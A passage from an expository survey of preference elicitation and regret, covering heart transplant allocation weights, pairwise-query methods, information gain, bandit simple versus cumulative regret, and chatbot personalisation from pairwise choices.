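- the average distance a heart travels

In one question, the second option had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list and slightly more life years per heart, but 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose either option or answer "too close to call", and could add a written explanation.

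The first phase of the interview uses cutting planes and lasts up to 30 questions. Like the older polyhedral methods, it constructs pairs of profiles whose comparison cuts through the analytic centre of the weights that are still possible. This works quickly in practice, but the number of questions it will take can't be known in advance, and the method can stall when the estimate must be very precise.

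The second phase, sieving, uses the fact that a person's favourite profile of length one is their own weight vector. The system covers the possible profiles with a grid of millions of points and searches for the person's favourite. It first discards every point that can't beat the current best under any weights still possible. It then draws a small random sample of the remaining points and asks enough pairwise questions to sort the sample.

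The sorted sample lets the system eliminate many points that the person never saw. If the person ranks $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$, then $w \cdot (x - y) \ge 0$ and $w \cdot (y - z) \ge 0$. If another point $q$ satisfies, for example, $x - q = 2(x - y) + \tfrac{1}{2}(y - z)$, then $w \cdot (x - q) \ge 0$, so $q$ can't be better than $x$ and the system drops it. With error-free answers, a round of sieving eliminates at least half of the remaining points on average, which bounds the expected number of questions.

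In simulations with six objectives and randomly drawn weights, Zilberstein and colleagues' combination of the two phases needed fewer questions than either phase alone and fewer than a minimax-regret rule. Sieving alone took more than 100 questions at high precision and cutting planes alone took up to about 50, while random questions didn't reach the target within 250. The combination needed about as many questions as a 2024 method by Ge and colleagues that searches one attribute at a time, but had 30% less error when the simulated answers were noisy.

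### What 26 participants wanted

The 26 participants who finished the study came from academic communities and answered an average of 39.8 questions (range 17 to 74) before the system had estimated their weights to within 0.05. Another 22 people, almost half of those who started, gave up after an average of 8.3 questions without supplying a utility function, and Zilberstein and colleagues removed them from the study. However, eight answers can be enough to choose from a list, as in the simulated housing study.

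After the main interview, each participant answered ten more questions chosen at random. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% if we leave out those where the participant said "too close to call". The figure rises to 93.6% if we also count answers that the weights contradict by no more than 0.1. Most of the failures therefore involved profiles of similar utility, where people are expected to make mistakes.

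Linear weights might still miss something that people can put into words. To check this, Zilberstein and colleagues had three large language models predict the validation answers of the 13 participants who had supplied written explanations, using those explanations and the participants' earlier answers.

| Method of prediction | Correct answers (13 participants) |
|---|---|
| Linear weights | 82.3% |
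| Language model alone | 64.6% to 73.1% |
| Language model that also sees the linear weights | 72.3% to 79.2% |
| Linear weights for clear cases, language model for close ones | 74.6% to 77.7% |

The best language model correctly predicted only four fewer of the 130 answers than the linear weights did, so the result doesn't establish that linear weights predict better than a capable model. But the explanations don't seem to contain an important preference that the weights left out.

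The system then averaged the participants' weights. Life years gained received 0.37 of the total, survival on the waiting list 0.28, and the overall transplant rate 0.12. The transplant rates for hard-to-match patients and for patients from disadvantaged communities received 0.10 and 0.09, and travel distance received 0.04. The participants' weights varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 0.20 for waiting-list survival.

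### From the weights to a policy

With the utility function fixed, Zilberstein and colleagues used data from January to March 2019 to find the allocation that would have been best given knowledge of every later arrival. They trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without knowing later arrivals, then tested it in a simulation of April to December 2019. The "greedy" policy in the table gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years.

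| Outcome | Current US policy | Greedy policy | Optimised policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
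| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility under the average weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Competitive ratio | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The competitive ratio is a policy's utility divided by the utility available with perfect foresight. The rise from 0.66 under the current policy to 0.95 under the optimised policy is large, but the greedy policy achieves about nine tenths of it without any interviews, with a ratio of 0.92. The elicited weights make the clearest difference for patients from disadvantaged communities, whose transplant rate is 5.4 percentage points higher under the optimised policy than under the greedy one.

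All the utilities in the table also come from the learned function, so they can't show whether that function is right. A direct check would have been to ask the participants one more pairwise question, whether they preferred the greedy or the optimised results.

### Solving for the weights from near-ties

*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) presents a more algebraic way to find the weights. A pairwise answer normally shows which policy is better but not by how much, so the method searches for pairs of policies between which the person is nearly indifferent. Each near-tie gives an equation for the weights.

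The method assumes that a computer can work out the best policy for any given weights, and that the person can also "do nothing", with a value of zero on every objective. It assumes that the person notices any difference in utility larger than $\delta$ and otherwise says that they can't tell. It has four steps:

1. Compute the best policy for each objective taken alone. Ask the person to compare these policies, keeping the winner each time, and use the final winner as a benchmark.
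2. Choose further policies whose value vectors point in new directions. This step takes no questions.
3. Compare each of these policies with a lottery that runs the benchmark with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise does nothing. Adjust $\alpha$ by repeated halving until the person can't tell the two apart. (If the other policy is better than the benchmark, put that policy in the lottery instead.)
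4. Solve the resulting linear equations for the weights and compute the best policy for them.

Suppose there are two objectives. The policy that is best on the first has the value vector (8, 2), and the one that is best on the second has (2, 6). The person's true weights are (0.5, 0.5), so the policies are worth 5 and 4, and the first becomes the benchmark. With $\delta = 0.1$, the search tries $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.8125. At the last value, the lottery is worth 4.06 and the person can't distinguish it from the policy worth 4. The near-tie gives

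$$0.8125\,(8w_1 + 2w_2) = 2w_1 + 6w_2.$$

Together with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, this gives $w_1 \approx 0.493$ after five questions in total. Six objectives require five such searches. If each search takes six questions, the interview has 35 questions, including the five in the first step. This total is close to the average in the heart transplant study.

The first step ensures that the benchmark is reasonably good, because a lottery over a nearly worthless policy would produce near-ties everywhere. When no weight is negative, the best policy is worth at most the sum of the values of the $d$ single-objective policies, so the best of those is worth at least $1/d$ of the optimum. Shao and colleagues prove that, allowing for near-ties in the comparisons, the chosen benchmark is worth at least $1/(2d)$ of the optimum when $\delta$ is small enough.

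They show that the method uses on the order of $d \log(d/\delta)$ questions. In the version with the better guarantee, which ignores directions in which the policies barely differ, the simple regret is at most on the order of

$$d^{13/6}\,\delta^{1/3}.$$

The method needs a reasonable number of questions, but its regret bound is weak. For six objectives, the bound's first factor is about 49. The simpler version of the method has a factor that grows exponentially with the number of objectives and exceeds 500,000 for six. The bound also scales with the cube root of the smallest difference a person can detect, so halving it requires someone who can detect differences one eighth as large. Shao and colleagues leave open whether the cube root is the best possible. With a fixed budget of questions, the system can stop the searches early, but the ratios will be less accurate.

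The proof limits the error in the policies' utilities rather than the error in the weights. Suppose the chosen policies have value vectors (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0.001). The estimate of the third weight may be very wrong, because the person can hardly notice a change of 0.001. But the second step looked for the policy that differs most in each new direction, so no other available policy does much better on the third objective, and the error barely affects the choice. The error would matter if a policy with a large third value were added later. A system can therefore use the learned weights to compute the best policy among those available now, but the weights may not be safe to reuse with other policies.

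The questions may also be hard to answer. Shao and colleagues show how to describe any policy exactly with at most $d + 1$ possible runs and their probabilities, such as a drive that usually takes 40 minutes but takes three hours when there is an accident. A random sample of runs could easily leave out the accident. The lotteries are a bigger difficulty. For someone choosing coffee beans, Shao and colleagues suggest that "doing nothing" could mean diluting the coffee with water, which is easy to taste. But a heart allocation committee would have to judge a 20% chance that nobody gets a transplant.

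### Information gain

A Bayesian system that wants to learn the utility function can choose questions by information gain, the expected fall in its uncertainty about the function. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(P) = -\sum_u P(u) \log_2 P(u).$$

Two equally likely functions have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. If $P_t$ stands for the current beliefs and $P_{t,y}$ for the beliefs after answer $y$, the information gain of a question is

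$$\mathrm{IG}(a,b) = \mathrm{Ent}(P_t) - \sum_y P(y \mid H_t)\,\mathrm{Ent}(P_{t,y}).$$

This number also equals the entropy of the answer minus the part that comes from the person's mistakes. So if the person makes no mistakes, the most informative question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict, and no pairwise question can yield more than 1 bit.

In the three-policy example, the system starts with 1.36 bits of uncertainty. Here are the three possible questions, again with error-free answers.

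| Question | Probabilities of the two answers | Information gain | Rise in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 60%, 40% | 0.97 bits | 1.4 |
| A or C? | 50%, 50% | 1.00 bit | 1.0 |
| B or C? | 90%, 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.6 |

Asking about A and C has the higher information gain, but asking about A and B improves the recommendation more. If the system asks about A and B and the person answers "A", the true function could be $u_1$ or $u_3$. The system then recommends A, and the person loses 2 units if the function is $u_3$. If the system asks about A and C and the person answers "C", the true function could be $u_2$ or $u_3$. The system then recommends B, and the person loses 6 units if the function is $u_3$.

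Since $u_3$ has a probability of 0.1, the remaining expected regret is 0.2 after the question about A and B and 0.6 after the question about A and C. This difference of 0.4 equals the difference between the two increases in expected utility. Information gain does not depend on the sizes of the losses. It is higher for the question about A and C only because that question leaves 0.36 bits of uncertainty on average, compared with 0.39 for the question about A and B.

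The mismatch can be much worse. Suppose a person is equally likely to value A, B and C at 10, 8 and 5 or at 10, 5 and 8. Asking whether the person prefers B or C yields a full bit of information, the most any pairwise question can yield, but the system will recommend A whatever the answer is.

One advantage of leaving out the losses is that the query rule doesn't depend on the scale chosen for each utility function, as long as answers are error-free. For example, multiplying every utility under $u_1$ by three changes the expected value of information but not the information gain. The scales still matter when the system recommends a policy by expected utility.

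### Entropy pursuit

Information gain also makes it easier to plan a whole interview. One-step rules based on the expected value of information can waste questions, as in Boutilier's ring of outcomes. In *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017) studied entropy pursuit, the rule that always asks the question with the highest information gain. They proved that under certain assumptions no plan for all T questions leaves less uncertainty on average than entropy pursuit does.

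The assumptions are that utility is linear, that the system may invent the options it shows, and that the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how far apart the options are. Suppose, for example, that the person gives their true preference 80% of the time and otherwise flips a coin, so that 90% of their answers are correct. The most informative question is then one that splits the system's beliefs evenly, and it yields

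$$1 - \mathrm{Ent}(0.9,\, 0.1) \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

This is less than 0.8 bits because the system cannot identify which answers were coin flips. No question can yield more than 0.53 bits, whatever the earlier answers were, so ten questions yield at most 5.3 bits.

The greedy rule reaches this limit if it can find an evenly split question every time, which it always can for pairwise questions with this kind of noise. Each question divides the possible weights by a plane through the origin. If 30% of the probability lies on one side of the plane, rotating the plane by 180 degrees swaps the sides and changes the share to 70%. If the distribution is continuous, the share changes without jumps, so at some angle it is exactly 50%. The system then constructs two options whose difference is perpendicular to that plane.

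This argument doesn't carry over to the logistic model. Two almost identical options can split the beliefs evenly, but the person's answer would be close to a coin flip and provide almost no information. A fixed list of policies also may not contain a pair that splits the beliefs evenly.

Pallone and colleagues also compared entropy pursuit with a knowledge-gradient rule, which selects the question that is expected to most improve the system's predictions of the person's choices. The two performed similarly at reducing uncertainty and predicting choices, but entropy pursuit required far less computation, so they recommended it for practical use. This is good evidence for using information gain to learn a person's preferences in general. But both measures concern preferences over many possible choices, so the comparison doesn't settle which rule gives the smaller regret when the person has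 to choose one policy.

### Questions aimed at a treatment rule

*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) provides a more relevant test, on Parkinson's disease. The policy assigns each patient one of two drug treatments, levodopa or a dopamine agonist. Patient data provide estimates of each drug's effects on 13 outcomes, including tremor, sleep and hallucinations. Clinicians have to supply the trade-offs between these outcomes by comparing two outcome profiles for a patient of a given age, sex and duration of illness.

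For patients with characteristics $x$, let $\Psi_x$ be the probability that a clinician would prefer a random outcome under the agonist to a random outcome under levodopa. The best rule prescribes the agonist when $\Psi_x$ is above 1/2. The loss from choosing the wrong drug is $|2\Psi_x - 1|$. If $\Psi_x$ is 0.8, the loss is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Giordani and colleagues choose the question with the highest information gain about $\Psi_x$, averaged over the patients whom the rule will cover. Suppose it is unknown how clinicians weigh severe hallucinations against severe sleep problems. An ordinary information-gain rule would give a question about this trade-off a high score. The targeted rule gives it a score of zero if the answer would provide no information about which drug's outcomes clinicians prefer.

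The calculation approximates $\Psi_x$ by a weighted average of the differences in utility between outcomes under the two drugs. The largest weights go to the pairs of outcomes whose ranking is most uncertain, since those can still change the result most. If beliefs about utility are Gaussian, this gives a formula for scoring a question without recalculating the beliefs for each possible answer.

The experiments used real patient records but simulated the clinician and many of the treatment effects. In the "mild" and "strong" scenarios, the agonist reduced tremor but impaired cognition, more so for older patients and over longer periods. Every method used the same utility model and started with the same 20 random comparisons. The next table gives the mean squared error in $\Psi_x$, multiplied by 1,000, for different numbers of comparisons.

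| What the questions aim to learn | Mild, 40 | Mild, 80 | Mild, 150 | Strong, 80 | Strong, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment effect $\Psi_x$ | 6.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| The preferred outcome in each relevant pair | 11.7 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| The whole utility function | 13.2 | 8.7 | 1.7 | 18.3 | 3.4 |
| Nothing in particular (random questions) | 12.4 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 24.3 | 11.3 |

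With a mild effect and 40 comparisons, trying to learn the whole utility function did no better than asking at random. With 80, the targeted rule had a policy regret of 0.012, about a quarter of the regret from learning the whole function. With 150, the targeted rule did only slightly better than the rule that asks about relevant pairs, but still clearly better than learning the whole function. When the drugs had nearly identical effects, all three informative rules performed about equally well.

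This strongly supports asking about what the decision needs when questions are scarce, although no real clinicians took part and the simulated one had a simple utility function. Even the targeted rule can select questions that don't affect the decision. A question that narrows the range for $\Psi_x$ from 0.7–0.95 to 0.8–0.85 yields information, but the patient should get the agonist either way. A rule based on the expected value of information would skip that question. Giordani and colleagues didn't include such a rule in their comparison, so the table may understate how much targeting can help.

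They also warn that the learned preferences may be less accurate for groups that are rare among the target patients. A hospital with much older patients couldn't safely reuse these preferences without asking more questions. For the same reason, a small regret on one list of policies is a poor guide to the regret on another.

### When the list will change

If the list of policies is final and one person must choose from it after about ten questions, the questions should be selected to help make that choice. Learning the remaining weights more accurately would take that person more time without improving the recommendation. Learning the whole function is much easier to justify when nobody has designed the policies yet, as in the heart transplant study, or when the same preferences will guide many decisions. A transplant system will use the function for years, so forty questions are not a lot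 to ask, though they would be for a single choice.

Reusing the utility function also requires that preferences stay the same for as long as it is used. A committee that revises its policy every ten years will have new members by the next revision, and those who remain may have changed their minds. It would probably do better to answer ten questions at each revision than 40 once.

Often the future list of policies is uncertain but can be partly predicted. A housing agency may know that its budget could fall by a fifth or rise by a tenth, and could simulate the policies available in each case. The system can then calculate how much a question would improve the recommendation for each list and average the results. The agency would answer questions only about trade-offs that could matter under at least one of those budgets.

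## Whether regret during the questioning should count

A housing official who compares two policies on paper loses only a little time if both are poor. Someone comparing two gaits for a robotic walking aid has to walk with each, so two bad gaits mean two uncomfortable walks, however good the final recommendation is. Cumulative regret adds up such losses, which simple regret leaves out. Researchers disagree about which a system should minimise, mostly because they have different applications in mind.

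### When a poor option costs more than a question

According to Bubeck and colleagues, regret during the test phase should count only when that is also the phase in which people use the result. It counts in a trial for a severe disease, because the patients who test the treatments are the ones who need a cure. In computer Go, a program spends as much computing time simulating a bad move as a good one, and only the move it finally plays matters, so regret during the simulations doesn't count.

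Tuning an exoskeleton falls somewhere in between. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022), in *POLAR*, built a toolbox for these devices that lets its operator choose between trying to keep regret low during the trials and selecting gaits for information gain. They also explain that describing a gait can't replace walking with it, because a person may ask for a faster gait and then find it uncomfortable once they have tried it.

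Much depends on how long the person will use the recommended policy. If they use it for $M$ periods, each as long as one trial, their total loss is

$$R_T + M\,r_T,$$

where $R_T$ is the cumulative regret of the trials and $r_T$ is the simple regret. When the system only describes policies, the first term is zero. For an exoskeleton, 40 trials of a few minutes matter little beside years of daily use, unless a bad gait could injure someone. If the person stops using the system soon after the last trial, the first term is most of the loss.

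### Strong and weak regret

Each query involves two policies, so cumulative regret needs a convention for combining their losses. Let $\ell(\pi)$ be the utility of the best policy minus the utility of $\pi$. Strong regret averages the two losses, while weak regret counts only the smaller one:

$$R_T^{\text{strong}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\ell(a_t) + \ell(b_t)}{2}, \qquad R_T^{\text{weak}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\{\ell(a_t),\, \ell(b_t)\}.$$

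Strong regret suits cases where a person has to go through both options, such as two walks. Weak regret suits cases where the person can use the better option and ignore the other, such as two drafts of a letter. Papers calculate regret differently. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) adds the two losses instead of averaging them, which doubles every figure. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) mostly counts rounds. A round adds 1 to strong regret unless both options are the best policy, and adds 1 to weak regret if neither is.

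In the three-policy example, suppose $u_1$ is the person's true function, so that A, B and C are worth 10, 8 and 5.

| Pair | Strong regret | Weak regret | Can the answer be informative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | 0 | No |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| A and C | 2.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B and C | 3.5 | 2 | Yes |

The only pair without strong regret is the best policy compared with itself, and the answer to that question is a coin flip whatever the person wants, so every informative question causes some strong regret. If the system still gives the three functions probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the expected strong regret is 1.6 for showing B twice and 2.1 for showing A and B. Asking about A and B therefore adds 0.5 units of regret, but it raises the expected utility of the recommendation by 1.4 per period, so the gain outweighs the added regret if the person uses the recommended policy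 for even one period. Asking about B and C adds 1.05 units and gains only 0.6 per period, so the gain takes two periods to outweigh the added regret.

Asking the same question about A and B does not increase weak regret. The better of the two policies is worth 8.6 on average, compared with 8.8 under perfect knowledge, so the expected weak regret is 0.2. Showing B twice would raise it to 1.6. The expected weak regret of a pair is a constant minus the pair's value as a menu, and Viappiani and Boutilier proved that with error-free answers the best menu is also a best question. A system that looks one step ahead can therefore minimise weak regret while asking the most valuable question, so simple regret conflicts with strong regret rather than weak regret.

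### Smaller cumulative regret, larger simple regret

Bubeck and colleagues proved that the two aims conflict in ordinary bandit problems, where the system tries one arm per round and observes a numerical reward. Suppose that, on every problem with rewards of 0 or 1, a method's expected cumulative regret after $n$ rounds is at most a constant times $\varepsilon(n)$. The constant may differ from problem to problem. Now take any three or more arms whose success probabilities are all different and all below 1. For at least one ordering of these arms,

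$$\mathbb{E}[r_n] \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best arm and the second best, and $D$ is a constant that depends on the method and the arms. The slower $\varepsilon(n)$ grows, the higher this floor on simple regret, and no recommendation rule can get below it.

The proof relies on the chance that the best arm does badly at first. The best methods for cumulative regret try each inferior arm only about $\ln n$ times. If the best arm returns only zeros at first, such a method can't distinguish it from a worthless arm and stops trying it after about $\ln n$ tries. An arm with a 60% success rate has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of returning zeros on ten tries in a row. Going from 100 to 10,000 rounds doubles $\ln n$, which only squares the probability of this mistake. If all arms are tried equally, the same increase in rounds gives the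 best arm 100 times as many tries, which raises the probability to the 100th power.

The order of the arms matters because a method that always tries the first arm has no regret when that arm is the best. The proof covers such methods by considering the case where the best and worst arms both return only zeros. The two arms then have identical results, so a method that happens to recommend the right one would recommend the wrong one if they were swapped. The theorem excludes success probabilities of 1 because an arm that always succeeds never returns a zero.

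For methods whose cumulative regret grows like $\ln n$, simple regret can fall no faster than a power of $n$. Equal allocation does much better in the long run. If the system recommends the arm with the highest average reward, then

$$\mathbb{E}[r_n] \;\le\; \sum_{i} \Delta_i \, e^{-\Delta_i^2 \lfloor n/K \rfloor},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between arm $i$ and the best arm, and $K$ is the number of arms. This bound falls exponentially, and no method can improve on an exponential rate in general.

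### Why low regret can still help at moderate budgets

A bound that shrinks exponentially can still take many rounds to become small. With 20 arms, 19 of which trail the best by 0.1, the bound for equal allocation drops below 0.01 only after about 10,500 rounds. Until then, equal allocation spends most of its tries on arms that already look poor. A method designed to keep cumulative regret low quickly concentrates on the leading arms, which are the most important to tell apart.

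Bubeck and colleagues compared equal allocation with UCB, a standard method for keeping cumulative regret low. In each round, UCB picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\text{average reward} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{\text{number of tries}}}.$$

The second term is a bonus for arms with few tries, and a larger $\alpha$ means more exploration. In simulations with 20 arms, averaged over 10,000 runs, neither UCB nor equal allocation was clearly better for small budgets (up to about 80 rounds in one experiment). At moderate budgets, UCB had lower simple regret. Equal allocation must eventually do better, but by then simple regret is often too small for a computer to represent, so Bubeck and colleagues advise reading their theorem as a result about very large budgets.

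A 40-question interview is far outside that range, so the theorem is a poor reason to keep asking about weak policies. Sequential halving also moves its questions towards the leading policies, even though it is judged only on its final choice. The warning about bad luck still applies to a short interview, because a system that drops a policy after one or two losses may have dropped the best one.

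### Three ways to recommend from the same record

After the last round, the system can recommend the arm with the highest average reward, the arm it has tried most often, or an arm drawn at random in proportion to how often it tried each one. Suppose it has tried A 20 times with 12 successes, B 12 times with 8 successes, and C 8 times with 3 successes. The first rule recommends B, whose average is 67%, compared with 60% for A. The second recommends A, and the third recommends A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%.

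The next table gives the rate at which Bubeck and colleagues could guarantee that simple regret falls as $n$ grows, for fixed arms.

| Recommended arm | With equal allocation | With UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Exponentially | As a power of $n$ that depends on the gaps |
| Most tries | No use, since all arms tie | As $n^{-2(\alpha-1)}$ |
| Random, in proportion to tries | Not at all | As $(\ln n)/n$ |

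Recommending the most-tried arm has the better guarantee for UCB because UCB returns to an arm only while it looks good, so the number of tries reflects the whole history. The exponent shows the trade-off between the two kinds of regret, since a larger $\alpha$ raises the bound on cumulative regret and lowers the bound on simple regret. In the simulations, however, recommending the arm with the highest average worked better than recommending the most-tried arm, even with UCB, so the weaker guarantee for the highest-average rule is probably due to a loose proof.

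These rates leave out constants that depend on the arms. No method can guarantee simple regret below $\tfrac{1}{20}\sqrt{K/n}$ for every possible set of reward distributions. Equal allocation and UCB both have guarantees within a logarithmic factor of that limit, so any preference between them must depend on what we know about the gaps.

### From average regret to a recommendation

The random rule looks silly beside the other two, but it comes with an exact identity: its expected simple regret equals cumulative regret divided by the number of rounds. The same argument works for pairs. Pick one of the $T$ rounds at random, each with probability $1/T$, then flip a fair coin to choose between the two policies in that round. Averaging over both random steps gives

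$$\mathbb{E}[r_T \mid H_T] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\ell(a_t)+\ell(b_t)}{2} = \frac{R_T^{\text{strong}}}{T}.$$

If a system's average strong regret is 1.2 units per query, the policy this lottery recommends is on average 1.2 units worse than the best. Under the convention of Puech and colleagues, the right-hand side becomes $R_T/(2T)$. The identity also holds for any block of rounds that the system fixes in advance. If the lottery draws only from the second half of the interview, the recommended policy's expected regret equals the average regret of that half, which should be lower if the system has been learning.

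The lottery ignores the person's answers. If it instead recommends the policy the person chose in the drawn round, and the person makes no mistakes, expected simple regret equals average weak regret. Under the logistic model, mistakes add at most 0.28 to expected simple regret, which is also the bound on the loss from offering a two-item menu.

A system that holds beliefs about the person's utility function doesn't need a lottery. The posterior-expected-utility rule has the lowest expected regret of any recommendation rule that uses the same record, so its expected regret is also at most the average strong regret. Low cumulative regret therefore guarantees a fairly good recommendation, although the theorem limits how good it can be. A good recommendation doesn't require low cumulative regret, because a system can also learn which policy is best by comparing all of them equally often, which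 makes its cumulative regret large.

### Which results survive the move to comparisons

The conversion applies to pairwise answers without further proof because it uses only the utilities of the policies in each pair. The guarantee for equal allocation also holds if the system compares each policy with random opponents, but it then applies to Borda scores rather than utilities.

The theorem doesn't transfer directly to pairwise comparisons. Its proof replaces the best arm with a worthless one and leaves the other arms unchanged, which is impossible with comparisons because a policy that starts losing raises its opponents' scores. A similar result for strong regret seems likely but would need its own proof. A system with low strong regret must eventually spend most rounds comparing the best policy with itself, and those rounds provide no information.

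The theorem would be false if translated directly to weak regret. Wang and Ding give a method whose expected total weak regret stays below a constant however long the questioning lasts. With that constant in place of $\varepsilon(n)$, the theorem's formula would imply that simple regret stays above some fixed level forever, but the probability that this method's current favourite is wrong shrinks towards zero. The method can keep comparing the best policy with its rivals, which adds no weak regret and still provides information.

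### One search for several aims

Wang and Ding use the same search for the best policy whether the aim is to identify that policy or to minimize weak or strong regret. The search requires a Condorcet winner but allows cycles among the other policies.

With eight policies, the search takes any one as champion and divides the other seven into blocks of one, two and four. The policy in the first block plays the champion. The two in the second block play each other, and the winner plays the champion. The four in the last block play a knockout, and the winner plays the champion. Each of these seven matches repeats the same question until one policy's share of wins is clearly different from 50%. Larger blocks get a larger share of the permitted error probability, which keeps the expected number of questions proportional to the number of policies.

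The next step depends on the aim. For identification, the system stops and recommends the champion. For weak regret, it keeps comparing the champion with every rival, and if some rivals appear to win, it holds a new knockout among them and the champion. For strong regret, it shows the champion against itself, returning to fresh searches from time to time if it doesn't know how long the process will last. The method therefore serves identification and weak regret together, while strong regret requires different behaviour after the search. Wang and Ding say they don't offer a single policy optimal for all three aims.

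For $N$ policies, a smallest margin $\Delta$ between any win rate and 50%, and a permitted error probability $\delta$, the expected number of questions before a recommendation is at most a constant times

$$\frac{N}{\Delta^2}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + \log\frac{1}{\Delta}\Big).$$

The joint method's expected total weak regret has a bound of the same form. Strong regret over $T$ rounds instead grows in proportion to $\log T$, because the system must keep reducing the chance that it is showing the wrong policy as both options.

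These guarantees suit long-running systems far better than interviews. With eight policies, a 5% error probability and a 70% win rate for the stronger side in every match, each match takes about 200 questions and the whole search about 1,400. The method also assumes that no two policies are equal. If two weak policies are evenly matched, the system may go on comparing them indefinitely, even though neither could be the winner. A variant avoids this if given a lower limit on the best policy's margin of victory.

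### Counting only the final policy

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view. It deals with training controllers and image generators, where a rater compares two sample runs. It minimises simple regret because people usually judge such a system by how well it performs after training.

Their method uses an existing set of comparisons to form beliefs about the reward and how the environment responds to actions. In each round it draws two complete guesses from these beliefs, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies once and asks the rater which run was better. At the end it recommends the best policy for the most probable guess. The three-policy example is an objection to this last step, because the same rule chooses A there although B has the higher expected utility.

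For $S$ states, $A$ actions, runs of $H$ steps and $T$ new comparisons, the bound on simple regret is of order $\sqrt{S^2 A H^3 / T}$, ignoring logarithms. For a single choice among $A$ options, it reduces to $\sqrt{A/T}$. The full formula also depends on the earlier comparisons. With eight options, ten earlier comparisons and a rater error rate of at most 20%, the bound (which holds with 85% probability) is about 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1 after 40 new questions. It falls to 0.1 after about 5,200 questions.

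The bound also offers little protection against a rater who is consistently wrong. Agnihotri and colleagues distinguish how consistently raters follow their own judgement from how close that judgement is to the true reward. But their formula measures errors against the rater's own judgement, and with consistency held fixed it even gives a lower error rate to a rater who knows less.

In the standard control tasks RiverSwim and MountainCar, the new method outperformed two methods from research on cumulative regret. This result supports simple regret less than it seems to, because one of those two methods received none of the earlier comparisons. The other did receive them, and the new method also produced images with higher final rewards than it did. The advantage in the control tasks remained when the new method assumed the wrong level of rater competence.

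Even a perfect method can have substantial simple regret if the budget is small. Guha (2026), in *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization*, separates the loss that no method could avoid from the loss caused by the method in use. Suppose there are 40 options, each with a 1 in 40 chance of being worth 1 and otherwise worth nothing, and one numerical test reveals an option's value. With perfect knowledge, the person would get 0.64 on average. With 20 tests, the best possible method gets 0.41, so its simple regret is 0.22, all of it due to the limited budget. Guha also notes that the Gittins index, a classic rule that is optimal when every reward counts but later rewards count less, is not optimal for a fixed budget of tests followed by one choice.

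### When every question is also a use

A chatbot that shows a user two answers to a question serves the user while learning from them. Puech and colleagues study a tutoring chatbot that can answer in six styles, such as rigorous proofs, worked examples or a short summary. Each student asks 24 questions, chooses between two answers to each, and then leaves. The best style can change from one question to the next, so there is no final policy to recommend, and the sum of the losses is the natural measure.

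Their method learns from earlier students which combinations of preferences are common, uses this as a prior for the next student, and updates it during the session. This is another answer to the objection that somebody has to invent the prior, though here the data come from the system's own questions.

Because the two answers must be in different styles, there is some regret even if the chatbot knows the student's preferences perfectly. This regret is lowest when the chatbot shows the best and second-best answers every time. Puech and colleagues subtract this unavoidable regret from the regret of random pairs and measure what share of the rest a method removes. On three groups of new students and new topics, their method removed 44% to 48%. This was 54% to 57% of what a reference method achieved when it could choose each student's preference weights in hindsight.

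A language model simulated all the students, so no real student judged the answers. To check the simulation, two of the researchers guessed which answer the described student would prefer in each of 204 pairs. The simulated choices matched their guesses 74.0% and 73.0% of the time, and the two researchers matched each other 69.6% of the time. The simulated choices are therefore about as good as the researchers' guesses.

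The unavoidable regret comes from requiring a comparison at every question. A working chatbot could show a single explanation when it was confident about the student's preferences, and add a second, probably worse, one only when the student's choice between them would improve later responses enough to justify it. A comparison at a student's last question would not help that student, although it might help the next student.

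## Noisy answers, estimated outcomes and wrong utility models

A system calculates the regret it reports from its own assumptions. In the three-policy example, one mistaken answer led a system that assumed there would be no mistakes to report zero regret, although the person lost 6 units. The figure can be just as wrong when every answer is correct but the estimates of the policies' outcomes are poor or the person's preferences don't have the form the system assumes.

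### Repeating a question

Suppose the person values A at 10 and B at 8 and answers according to the logistic model with a slope of 0.5, which means more mistakes than the slope of 1 used so far. They choose A with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5(10-8)}} \approx 0.73.$$

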